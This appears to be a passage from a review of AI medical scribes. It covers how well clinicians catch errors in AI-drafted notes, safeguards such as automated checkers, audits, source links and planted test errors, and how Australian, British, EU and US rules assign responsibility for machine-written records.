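*Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, 13 of which address them directly. Those 13 treat review by the clinician as the central safeguard but give little guidance on how to check the text or how long checking should take. Atiku calls this a "drafting fiction" because the text counts as provisional until a clinician approves it, and that approval is then supposed to protect against any risk created by the software and the workload. This works only if clinicians look for errors and can find them.

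Two findings bear on the first assumption. Doctors who signed dictated notes removed about half of the significant errors that transcriptionists had left, and physicians answering messages missed two thirds of the planted errors. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot in which the New York hospital used AI to summarise 100 real general medicine admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of those written by physicians, yet senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies in the summaries that began as AI drafts. If the residents had edited in proportion to the errors, they would have changed the AI summaries more. William Small, the study's lead author, warned that the software can convince clinicians that its text is correct.

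Fewer studies have tested the second assumption, that the review takes place. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI at least weekly to write clinical documents. Most used ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries. On average they said they checked 70% of drafts line by line, although 64% had already come across an error that could have affected a patient. Greater trust in the software was modestly correlated with less checking (ρ = −0.31). Trust may lead users to check less, or checking too little may keep their trust high. The true share may well be below 70%, since people are often reluctant to admit skipping a safety check.

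### The time review takes

Ohde, Rost and Overgaard (2025), in *The Burden of Reviewing LLM-Generated Content*, questioned whether human review can make generated text safe with little effort. Reading closely enough to catch a plausible error is demanding and can use up much of the time the draft saved. *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At 20 notes a day, that comes to 90 minutes.

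The five-centre American study shows how little room there is for more checking. Clinicians with a scribe saved 16 minutes of documentation time per eight scheduled hours, after whatever reviewing they already did. Spread over 20 notes, this is

16 × 60 ÷ 20 = 48 seconds per note.

A rule that made clinicians spend another 48 seconds on each draft would cancel the average time saved. Rebecca Andrews, a UConn physician, told TechTarget that the saved time "has now been replaced with the time that's required to review."

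Some drafts take longer to review because the reviewer has to work out what they leave out. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* analyses online discussions among clinicians, including one who had received an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. The summary listed the new medicines but didn't explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant, or mention whether the patient had had a seizure. A reviewer would have had to notice these gaps and search the original records to fill them.

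Unlike some other studies, *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a non-randomised controlled trial, did not find a heavier burden. The average number of revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among physicians with AI and from 1.27 to 1.23 among those without it, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Fewer revisions could mean that the drafts were better or that people read them less carefully.

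Clinicians could save time by checking notes only for errors that can cause serious harm, such as a wrong dose, a missing allergy or a "does" that should be "doesn't". These errors are worth checking for even when they are rare. But a doctor who checks only for these could miss a false history that makes a wrong plan look right.

### A second model that checks the first

Software can do part of the checking. A typical checker splits the note into single statements, searches the transcript or the patient's record for evidence on each, and has a language model label each one as supported or unsupported. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on summaries of hospital stays. The system agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict on up to 92.7% of statements, while the best agreement between individual clinicians was 88.5%. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare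 LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians reviewed 104 AI-written summaries that had gone through a similar checker and judged 97 clinically consistent. Both tests concern the software's accuracy and don't show whether doctors who have a checker sign notes with fewer errors.

Companies already build checkers into scribes. HLTH (2025) reports that the scribe company Abridge tested its checking model on more than 10,000 clinical encounters and found that it caught 97% of invented content, compared with 82% for the general-purpose model GPT-4o. Abridge used its own benchmark, and a catch rate alone doesn't show how often the checker flags correct text.

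Because most sentences in a note are correct, even a checker that rarely flags a correct sentence can raise mostly false flags. Suppose a doctor signs 20 notes a day, each 30 sentences long, and 11.5% of the notes contain one invented sentence, the rate found at UC Davis. That is an average of 2.3 invented sentences among 600. A checker that catches 97% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other sentences would raise about 32 flags a day, of which about two (7%) would be real. If it wrongly flagged 1%, it would raise about eight, of which 27% would be real. Doctors might learn to dismiss the first checker's flags, as nurses do with alarms that are mostly false.

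Unsupported statements are also hard to define. In an example from Abridge, a conversation covers continuing metformin and monitoring blood sugar, and the note mentions diabetes although nobody said the word. The company calls this a reasonable inference. It usually is, but doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions. Physicians at UC Davis rated a false statement that a patient had diabetes among the more dangerous errors.

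A checker that starts from the sentences in the note can't find missing content. To do that, it would have to list the facts in the conversation, look for each one in the note, and then determine which omissions matter.

The best evidence from everyday practice comes from radiology. *RadCLARE* describes software that searches radiologists' finished reports for errors in meaning, highlights them and suggests corrections. After the software was introduced in June 2023, the monthly error rate in final reports fell significantly for every type of scan, by day and by night, and for radiologists of every rank. Other changes may have contributed, since this is a before-and-after comparison. The result also may not apply to clinic notes, which use a wider vocabulary than radiology reports.

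RadCLARE checks a report only after the radiologist has finished it. If a hospital used the same order for scribes, clinicians would read the draft before seeing any flags. If flags appear first, clinicians may read only the flagged sentences and treat the rest as safe. Even when flags appear afterward, knowing that a second check will follow could make clinicians read less carefully. The checker would then have to catch enough extra errors to make up for the ones clinicians stopped finding.

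### Audits and edit rates

Audits can find errors that both the clinician and the checker missed. They don't protect notes already signed, but they can show that reviewing has become careless or that an update has made the software worse. A testing report from south-west England, which Atiku cites, found that scribes' accuracy varied over time because suppliers kept updating the software, so a single test before purchase is not enough.

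UC Davis tried two inexpensive methods on real notes. One was a survey form that took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, not counting the time to read the draft. Despite repeated reminders, most of the 31 physicians rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, and the pilot collected 356 of a possible 620 ratings. The other method, tracking how much physicians edited the drafts, required no extra work from them, but technical problems limited the note-level data to 960 of 7,545 notes.

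Taylor recommends watching for rises in both heavily edited and unedited notes as early signs of a change in vigilance. Neither is easy to interpret. In the pilot, ear, nose and throat doctors gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a larger share of their notes than any other specialty with data. If a hospital penalised unedited notes, doctors might learn to change a word or two before signing. UC Davis is testing how well the edit data match physicians' ratings, but it has not shown that monitoring reduces errors.

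A proper audit compares signed notes with what happened in the visit. Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, propose sampling finished hospital records before the bill goes out, while staff can still correct them. A reviewer would label each factual statement as supported, unsupported or impossible to decide, and calculate

unsupported-statement rate = unsupported ÷ (supported + unsupported).

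If the rate passed a limit set in advance, the hospital would investigate, narrow the tool's use or pause it. According to the paper, this requires trained reviewers and could delay billing. The paper reports no trial of the scheme, and its listed affiliations include Accuity, a documentation-review company.

Audits need large samples when errors are rare. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error and doctors miss two thirds of these, about 3.5% of signed notes will have one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 7%, auditors would need about 640 notes from before the change and 640 from after it. Listening to a 15-minute recording for each note would take 160 hours per batch. Small audits can still find glaring problems, but finding no serious errors in 50 notes would be weak reassurance, because this would happen about one time in six even at a 3.5% error rate (0.965⁵⁰ ≈ 17%).

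Hospitals could learn more from each audit by identifying the stage at which an error arose. Ekstrom suggests first measuring the transcript's word errors by language and accent, then checking whether the software attributed remarks to the right speaker, and finally checking what the note left out. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* argues for auditing transcripts because they preserve reasoning and patients' preferences that notes may omit. Vendors would have to supply time stamps, speaker labels and word error rates.

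Every such audit needs the recording or transcript, but privacy guidance encourages hospitals to delete them. Atiku reports that Manitoba tells users to keep recordings for 30 days, while Scottish guidance calls for automatic deletion unless there is a legal or operational need to keep them. A hospital could draw its audit sample within the first month, but if a patient complained a year later, it would have no recording or transcript to check the note against.

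### Links from the note to its source

Links from AI-written text to its source are meant to make checking faster. Abridge describes its version in *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*. The clinician highlights any text in the note, and the software highlights the matching passage of the transcript. A double click plays the audio. After its pilot, NYU Langone added a similar feature that links every fact in an AI summary to the original clinical note.

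*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested summaries of invented patient records in which clicking a sentence opened the source note at the matching line. The 46 medical students, residents and senior doctors who took part gave the design 86 out of 100 on a standard usability scale and said it saved them from scrolling through long notes. The study didn't measure whether they caught more errors. One co-author was from the company Abstractive Health.

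*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) reports a test of whether links to source data help ordinary readers check summaries. Sixty people recruited online compared summaries of basketball games with tables of statistics. Each person judged two summaries with links to the table and two without. In the faulty summaries, the researchers had changed a number by no more than two. The links made people 20% faster and slightly more confident in their answers, but no better at finding errors.

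If this held for clinical notes, links would take about 54 seconds off a 4.5-minute edit, which could leave time for other checks. But the readers had a table in front of them, no patients waiting, and a reward for each correct answer. Doctors without those incentives might not click the links, or might take the presence of a link as proof. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which evaluates clinical answers backed by verbatim quotations, warns that citations can create a false sense of validation and that professionals may not have time to check them.

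The reliability of links also depends on how the software matches a summary sentence to its source. The system that Parambath and colleagues tested picks the most similar sentence in the note and counts the match as verified if the similarity score is at least 0.70. But a sentence can closely resemble its source and still contradict it, as "the patient does not take aspirin" contradicts "the patient takes aspirin." The interface also shows only one source sentence, even when the summary combines several.

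Links from a draft note to the visit recording can be accurate even when the linked text is about another patient. One clinician interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described a draft that included a discussion of a chemotherapy order because a nurse had come into the room to talk about someone else. The recording would confirm every word of that discussion. Like automated checkers, links also don't help with missing content, because only text that appears in the draft can be linked.

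*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes an editor that places each drafted section beside a chart of the patient's data, so physicians can see the evidence without clicking. Three physicians reviewed 24 cases, changed 8.3% of the content on average and found no safety-critical problems. The pilot was very small, and the low edit rate could mean either that the drafts were good or that the physicians checked them only lightly.

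### Marking doubtful passages

Software could direct the reader's attention by highlighting the parts of a draft that are most likely to be wrong. *HILL* (2024) describes a tool that highlights statements a chatbot has probably made up. The study surveyed 17 people about the interface, interviewed five users, and concluded that the tool helped people treat the chatbot's answers with more caution. It tested general question answering, not clinical notes.

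Using a model's own probabilities to choose which parts of its output to highlight seems to work badly. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers used an AI tool that suggested code. Highlighting the words to which the model had given a low probability was no better than having no highlights. When the tool instead highlighted the parts that another model predicted a programmer would change, people finished faster and made more targeted edits.

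A language model can give a low probability to the wording of a true statement and a high probability to the wording of a false one. "Lungs clear on examination" is a common phrase in notes, so a model might give it a high probability even when nobody examined the lungs. A highlighter trained on clinicians' past corrections might do better, and hospitals have plenty of edited drafts to train it on. But it would learn to predict the errors that clinicians already notice, along with their stylistic changes. Errors that everyone misses would stay unmarked, and readers might then trust those passages more.

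### Judging first, and learning from failures

A different approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such measures, called cognitive forcing functions, on 199 people recruited online. Participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrate in a meal, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions more than explaining the suggestions did, but didn't eliminate it. Participants rated the most effective designs worst, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

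Clinicians who commit to a correct judgement before seeing advice can still give it up. Goddard's general practitioners and the physicians using CORA did so about a third of the time when the advice was wrong. Neither study had a group that saw the advice first, so the share might have been higher if the clinicians had not committed to a judgement beforehand.

The equivalent for a scribe would be to have the doctor dictate one line with the main problem and the plan before the draft appears. The software could then flag any conflict between that line and the draft. This would take a few seconds and might help with the priorities and reasoning that links and fact-checkers miss. It wouldn't catch a wrong dose in the medicine list unless the doctor had mentioned the dose. No one appears to have run a trial of this with clinical notes.

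Training can also change how much people trust a tool. In the process-plant experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some participants saw the diagnostic aid fail during training, while the others only heard that it could. Those who had seen failures later checked significantly more of the readings behind each diagnosis, though still not all of them. The AI-literacy trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether general courses have a similar effect.

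Hospitals could easily imitate Bahner's method by having new users correct a few drafts from their own specialty that contain real past errors. The errors would need to vary, because someone who has seen only records of examinations that never happened may learn to look for those and still overlook a missing allergy, just as Skitka's students learned to avoid errors of commission but not of omission. How long the benefit lasts is also uncertain, since a long run of good drafts could undo it.

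### Planted errors

Airports face a similar problem, because baggage screeners almost never see a real bomb. Software called threat image projection occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The screener responds as if it were real, and the software then reveals that it was a test. Screeners therefore have something to find and get immediate feedback, both of which are otherwise rare.

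In the laboratory experiments reported in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that people miss far more targets when only 1% or 2% of images contain one than when half do. When targets were rare, people became less willing to report one, but no worse at telling targets from other objects. Several remedies failed, but a brief period of retraining with frequent targets and full feedback worked. People then stayed more willing to report targets even when they became rare again.

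*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) showed that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening service. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer. The study didn't test whether regularly adding known cases would improve performance.

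Drafted notes differ from X-rays. Errors of some kind are common in them, so rarity is mainly a problem for serious errors, and that problem will grow as the software improves. A planted error could also harm someone. If the doctor overlooks a planted false allergy and signs the note, the software must remove it before anyone else can read the note. If that step failed, the patient's record would contain a deliberate falsehood. Planting errors in practice drafts would be safer, although doctors would know they were being tested.

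Planting errors in drafts would let hospitals directly measure how often each doctor misses them, which no other safeguard does. If one in every 100 drafts contained a planted error, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would get one a week, or about 45 in a working year. If the doctor missed two thirds of them, the estimated miss rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to identify someone who hardly reads the drafts, but not to rank colleagues. Doctors might resent the planted errors as a trap, particularly if the hospital used the results for discipline.

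### Practice without the machine

The safeguards described so far are meant to improve individual reviews. Scheduled work without AI is meant to preserve the skill that reviewing depends on, and it may also restore attention. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this effect on attention with the simulated flight task from the earlier complacency research. Participants who took over the engine gauges by hand for ten minutes detected significantly more failures after the automation resumed control. The experiment covered only three half-hour sessions, so it can't show how weekly or monthly periods of work without AI would affect a clinician.

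The colonoscopy research is less encouraging about regular practice without AI. In the four Polish centres, doctors still did nearly half of their diagnostic examinations unassisted after AI was introduced, far more than any hospital would probably schedule as a safeguard. If they lost skill, that much unassisted work was not enough to prevent it. But if the fall in detection rates came from different patients or chance, the study is no evidence against the safeguard.

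Lung specialists nevertheless like the idea of practising without AI. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, surveyed 118 of them in ten countries. Of these, 84% supported training sessions without AI, and 70% supported rules that included a minimum number of procedures without it. These are opinions about procedures, mostly from people whose hospitals had barely begun to use AI. Marchi and Corbetta also write that American regulators require pilots to fly a minimum number of hours by hand, but the Federal Aviation Administration's 2013 safety alert on the subject only encouraged airlines to promote manual flying.

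Smith and Judeh propose testing clinicians as well as giving them practice. Clinicians would periodically review matched sets of standard cases with and without AI, and the hospital would track the problems they catch, their false alarms and speed. A decline in unassisted performance would lead to more training or less automation. The results would describe the department as a whole, which might make clinicians more willing to take part.

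In outage drills, staff across the organisation practise finding paper forms, identifying patients without scanners and sending results by hand. In the outage reports that Larsen and colleagues collected, staff often lacked or ignored procedures. This is evidence that staff need better preparation, but it doesn't show that drills provide it. A full drill also takes staff away from patients. Switching off only the scribe for an afternoon would take much less staff time and test note-writing more directly, but it wouldn't prepare anyone for a ransomware attack.

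### Time, and the conflicts between safeguards

Atiku recommends that future guidance include protected time for review, but this too is only a proposal. Protected time seems necessary if hospitals want more careful checking, because an extra minute on each of 20 notes takes 20 minutes a day, the length of at least one appointment. In the five-centre study, clinicians with a scribe also saw slightly more patients, so some of the time the scribe freed may already have gone to those extra visits.

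Extra time alone may not be enough. In the pathology experiment, removing the countdown didn't reduce how often the AI misled experts. A doctor who believes the draft is fine also has little reason to spend an extra minute checking it for errors.

Several safeguards work against one another. A good automated checker makes the final note more reliable, which gives clinicians a sensible reason to check less. Their reviewing skill may then fade. Planted errors keep people alert by making the tool seem worse than it is, so they may also lead doctors to reject correct text. Source links make checking quicker but seem to raise confidence without improving accuracy.

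The safeguards also differ greatly in how much time they take. A clinician who worked without the scribe one day in ten would lose about 16 minutes on that day, or an average of 1.6 minutes a day. Reading every note for another minute would take 20 minutes a day, more than the scribe saves. Occasional practice, targeted training and sampled audits are therefore much easier for hospitals to fit in than longer review of every note. If careful reading of every note were necessary for safety, the average scribe would no longer save time, although clinicians might still want it for other reasons, such as being free to look at the patient.

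| Safeguard | Acts mainly on | Tested on | Result | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician review | Attention | Clinicians with real records | Removed about half of the significant errors left in dictated notes; AI hospital summaries had fewer edits but more errors | Can use up the time saved |
| Second model as checker | Attention | Radiologists with real reports | Fewer errors after introduction, in a before-and-after comparison | False flags; readers may rely on it |
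| Surveys and edit monitoring | Attention | Clinicians with real notes | Workable, but no evidence of fewer errors | Edit rates are a poor guide to checking |
| Sampled audits | Attention | Proposed as a routine safeguard | Unknown | Many hours of expert time; needs recordings |
| Links to the source | Attention and trust | Clinicians with invented records; lay readers with sports summaries | Clinicians liked them; lay readers were 20% faster but found no more errors | No help with missing content |
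| Marking doubtful passages | Attention | Programmers and chatbot users | Helped programmers when the marks predicted their edits | Unmarked errors may look safe |
| Judging before seeing the draft | Attention and trust | Lay people choosing ingredients | Less over-reliance | Slower and unpopular |
| Training with real failures | Trust | People running a simulated plant | More checking, but still incomplete | May wear off |
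| Planted errors | Attention | Laboratory image searches | Brief retraining with frequent targets and feedback reduced misses | A planted error could reach the record |
| Scheduled work without AI | Skill and attention | People in a flight simulation | More failures detected afterwards; effect on skill unknown | Time saving lost on those days |
| Outage drills | Skill | Proposed | Unknown | Takes staff from patients |
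| Protected review time | Attention | Proposed | Unknown | Fewer appointments |

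## Who answers for a machine-written record, and what do the rules require?

The rules for machine-written records rely as heavily as hospitals do on clinicians to review drafts before signing them. In Australia and Britain, official guidance makes the clinician who approves a draft responsible for its content. Regulators there also do not regulate an AI scribe as a medical device if it only documents what was said and a clinician reviews the result. Both approaches depend on clinicians catching errors, but in researchers' tests clinicians often missed them.

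### What a signature commits the clinician to

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (August 2025) leaves clinicians responsible for the accuracy of an AI scribe's summaries. NHS England took the same position in a letter to hospital executives on 29 July 2026. Its *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) requires users to review, validate and approve anything a scribe generates before anyone relies on it for patient care. Before AI, a doctor who signed a dictated note was already responsible for it, even if a transcriptionist had typed the wrong dose.

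"Responsible" can mean several things here. The signer has a duty to check the draft. If an error harms a patient, a court may have to decide who pays compensation, and a professional body may have to decide whether to discipline the clinician. The guidance settles little beyond the duty to check.

Employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence, so a hospital can still face a claim even if a doctor signed the note. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, in the version that applied until July 2026, warned hospitals that they might still be liable for claims involving AI products. It advised them to limit this risk through contracts that set out the supplier's liability.

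A clinician who signs a record without noticing an error isn't always negligent. In England and Australia, a patient who sues usually has to show that the clinician's care fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused the harm. If most careful doctors would have missed the error, the patient may be unable to prove that the signer was negligent, and may receive no compensation unless the hospital or the vendor is liable for something else.

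### Who could have prevented the error?

The main objection to holding the signer responsible is that an individual doctor will struggle to detect rare errors. Suppose a scribe adds a false drug allergy to one note in 2,000. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day for 220 days a year will receive about two such notes a year (4,400 ÷ 2,000 = 2.2), too few to reveal a pattern even if the doctor catches both. A hospital group with 1,000 such doctors receives ten a day, and the vendor's customers together receive many more.

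The vendor can also prevent these errors with less effort. If each of those 1,000 doctors spent another 30 seconds per note looking for false allergies, it would take about 167 hours of doctors' time a day, whereas the vendor could fix the fault once for everybody. A common principle in the economics of law places liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For a recurring software fault, that is rarely the person signing the note.

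Hospitals and vendors also control much of what determines whether review succeeds. A vendor's update can change the kinds of errors the model makes. The hospital chooses the product and decides how many patients each doctor sees. In *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026) accepts that the signer remains responsible but blames schedules and productivity targets that fill the time AI saves with other work. Bala contributes analysis for a medical billing company.

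The case for leaving responsibility with the signer is strongest for errors that contradict what happened in the visit. Only the clinician examined the patient, and in most visits no other staff heard the conversation. Bala argues that a proofreader can check the wording, but only a physician can check whether the note is true. If three parties share responsibility, each can blame the other two. Sharing liability could also give doctors less reason to check, since they would know that the vendor will pay for missed errors.

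These are good reasons to give the signer a duty to check, but weaker reasons to make the signer solely liable for a failure. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't give a doctor more time or a better memory of the visit. It would make more sense to divide liability according to what each party could have known. The signer would answer for a draft that plainly conflicted with the visit, the hospital for a schedule that left no time to read it, and the vendor for recurring faults and careless updates. To do this, a court would need the draft, the signed note and preferably the recording, which hospitals often delete within weeks.

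### Documentation tool or medical device?

Medical-device law can place duties on vendors before anyone is harmed. But whether it applies depends on a product's intended purpose, and vendors have mostly sold scribes as tools for paperwork, not for diagnosis or treatment.

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), explained how it applies this test in the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July. Its Australian counterpart, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), uses many of the same examples in its current guidance on digital scribes. Both draw the line at new clinical content:

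| Function | Usually outside device law | Usually a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and letters | Transcribes or summarises what was said | Suggests diagnoses or treatments the clinician didn't mention |
| Orders | Puts orders from the conversation into a form for the clinician to confirm | Decides which tests are needed and orders them without confirmation |
| Billing and diagnostic codes | Matches codes to conditions somebody named aloud | Generates diagnostic conclusions |

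A single product can have functions in both columns. For example, if a doctor says "diabetes", a scribe can propose the matching code and remain an administrative tool. But if the doctor mentions only metformin and the scribe infers diabetes, it no longer fits either regulator's example of an administrative tool, because both examples exclude codes deduced from implicit information.

Whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intended it to do. The MHRA expects manufacturers to design against invented content, but it doesn't treat an unintended output as changing the product's purpose. A scribe that sometimes invents a diagnosis can therefore remain a documentation tool, while one designed to suggest correct diagnoses is a device. The invented diagnosis may be more dangerous, because a doctor who expects a summary isn't watching for diagnostic suggestions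 in it.

Two identical scribes can also differ in legal status if only one manufacturer advertises that its product guides diagnosis. The TGA does not accept a disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" as proof that a scribe is not a medical device if its features or advertising suggest otherwise.

Critics think regulators have drawn the line in the wrong place, because summarising already involves clinical judgement. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* describes scribes as "inference machines" that select what is important enough to include. The Medical Republic's *How did AI scribes slip through the TGA loophole?* reports that a questioner at a conference made a similar point to a TGA official, arguing that choosing what to write down replaces a clinical function.

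Australia's TGA gives a discharge-summary tool as an example of software that is not a medical device, on the assumption that the software doesn't determine what is relevant in the patient's record. The matching British example has no such condition. A language model that reduces a long hospital record to one page has to leave most of it out, so it is hard to see how it could avoid judging relevance. Elsewhere in the TGA's guidance, though, selecting information makes a tool a device only if the tool does so to generate diagnostic or treatment suggestions. A vendor could reasonably read the two passages in different ways.

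### England changes its position

Until the summer of 2026, England treated summarising more strictly than transcribing. In version 2 of its guidance, NHS England advised that a tool that only transcribed speech was probably not a medical device, but one that used generative AI to summarise it probably was. To join the national list of scribe suppliers, companies had to register with the MHRA as makers of at least a Class I device, the lowest risk class.

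The MHRA's guidance of 29 July reversed this for tools that only summarise. NHS England removed the explanation of how device law applies to scribes from its own guidance, according to the law firm Bristows' commentary, *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology*. Another firm's summary, Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, dates version 3 of the NHS guidance to 29 July and describes device registration as a condition of joining the list only where applicable.

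In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the trade body techUK welcomed the regulatory clarity. The Royal College of Physicians objected that clinicians and hospitals would bear more of the responsibility for inaccurate or missing content, which would have been shared under a regulated device framework. The college wants AI scribes to do more, including helping doctors order the right tests, and fears that a safety failure now would lead to harsher restrictions later.

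The change probably removed less protection than one would expect from this dispute. Only devices in Class IIa and above need certification from an outside body, so Class I registration would not have required an independent test of each scribe. But registration did require vendors to monitor their products after sale, which might reveal faults too rare for any one doctor to notice.

Hospitals can try to recover some of this by contract. NHS England expects them to secure rights to audit the supplier, monitor and address its performance, and manage changes, including updates to its AI model. A large hospital may have the lawyers and bargaining power to get such terms, but a small practice may have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

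### Enforcement in Australia

Besides issuing guidance, the TGA identified about 100 suppliers of digital scribes, received 40 replies to a voluntary survey and examined the 12 most widely used products. *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (Information Age, 2026) reports that eight had functions that probably made them medical devices, two needed further investigation and two were unlikely to be devices. Many had started as transcription tools, and some suppliers may not have considered that new features could change a product's legal status.

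Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA's product quality division, announced in August 2026 that the agency's review of AI scribes had moved into compliance action. The TGA is targeting suppliers whose scribes operate as medical devices without approval, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026). Duffy also described a lack of controls for monitoring the products in use. The action concerns unapproved functions, not a particular error in a patient's record, and Duffy said no new legislation was planned.

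A supplier whose scribe now counts as a medical device can withdraw it, remove the function that made it a device, seek approval or use an exemption for decision-support software. To qualify for the exemption, the software must only support a clinician's judgement, must not analyse information from another medical device, and must show how it generated each recommendation. Exempt software doesn't have to be on the national register, but other device rules still apply.

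The TGA also asks clinicians to assess regularly whether an update has added functions that make their scribe a medical device and, if so, whether it is registered or exempt. That is a lot to expect of a family doctor whose software may change overnight. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells staff to check that their organisation has approved the product, which leaves more of the investigation to the employer.

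In a government document quoted in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA warning around digital scribe safety*, Australian officials acknowledge that quality assurance depends on clinicians reviewing the digital scribe's output before they upload it. Attwooll (2026) reports in *‘Little oversight’* that heavily redacted briefing papers show official unease about the lack of oversight.

### The European Union and the United States

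Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and remain aware of what the article calls "automation bias". Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

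Medical software generally counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. A scribe that is not a medical device would therefore normally not be covered by Article 14, which requires human oversight, even though its users are also prone to automation bias. The Act as adopted in 2024 would apply the high-risk rules to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

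American law also separates administrative software from devices, and it exempts some decision-support software. The exemption applies only if the software does not analyse medical images or signals and the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on this exemption, saying it would not enforce device requirements on otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

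The American and Australian exemptions are both based on the idea that clinicians judge a recommendation better when they can see the reasons for it. The experiments with highlighted X-rays and with citations in the dermatology system CORA give little support for this idea.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It covers hospitals' own practices, including governance, staff training, monitoring after installation and confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance applies to AI tools generally, so a hospital can use it for AI scribes that fall outside medical device law.

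### What each party has to do

| Rule or guidance | Clinician | Hospital or clinic | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care | Review each summary, ideally straight after the visit; label it as AI-assisted; report harm and near misses | Put arrangements in place to assess performance | No direct duties |
| TGA | Verify the record; check the tool's regulatory status | No separate duties for scribes | Define the purpose of each function; get approval or an exemption for device functions |
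| MHRA | No direct duties | No direct duties | Reassess the product after every change; reduce risks through design before relying on warnings |
| NHS England | Review, validate and approve all output | Train staff; monitor risks, including automation bias; make incident reporting clear | Meet contract terms on audit, performance and updates |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Oversee the system | Assign trained people with authority to do so | Design the system so that oversight can be effective |
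| US Food and Drug Administration | No direct duties | No direct duties | Show the basis for recommendations, or meet device requirements |
| Joint Commission (voluntary) | Follow the hospital's policies and training | Govern and monitor AI tools; encourage safety reports | No direct duties |

None of these documents sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or requires vendors of ordinary documentation scribes to show that clinicians can catch them. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care tells clinicians to guard against automation bias, but gives no method beyond reviewing the output. It acknowledges that rigorous evidence on scribes' safety and performance is lacking, yet expects clinicians to judge from the available information whether a product suits their patients.

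Two rules come closer to requiring a test of the reviewer. Article 14 requires oversight that can be effective. A manufacturer might demonstrate this by testing users, though the article sets no pass mark. Version 2 of the NHS England guidance told hospitals to audit clinical documentation and to collect their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. An audit of signed notes would show how many errors remained after review. If the hospital also audited the drafts, it could calculate how many errors the reviewers had removed.

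Coiera and Fraile-Navarro argue that vendors have little commercial reason to publish safety data when no regulator demands it. They suggest mandatory incident reporting for generative medical AI, surveillance after products go on sale, and repeated evaluation as the underlying models change. They say that rules written for devices that stay the same may not suit software that keeps changing, but they don't claim that current scribes have been shown to be unsafe.

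Mandatory reporting would reveal only the errors that somebody noticed and traced to the software. A doctor who finds a false allergy in an old note may assume that a colleague misheard the patient. The Australian advice to label AI-assisted records would help doctors trace such errors, as long as the label stays with the text when someone copies it into another note.
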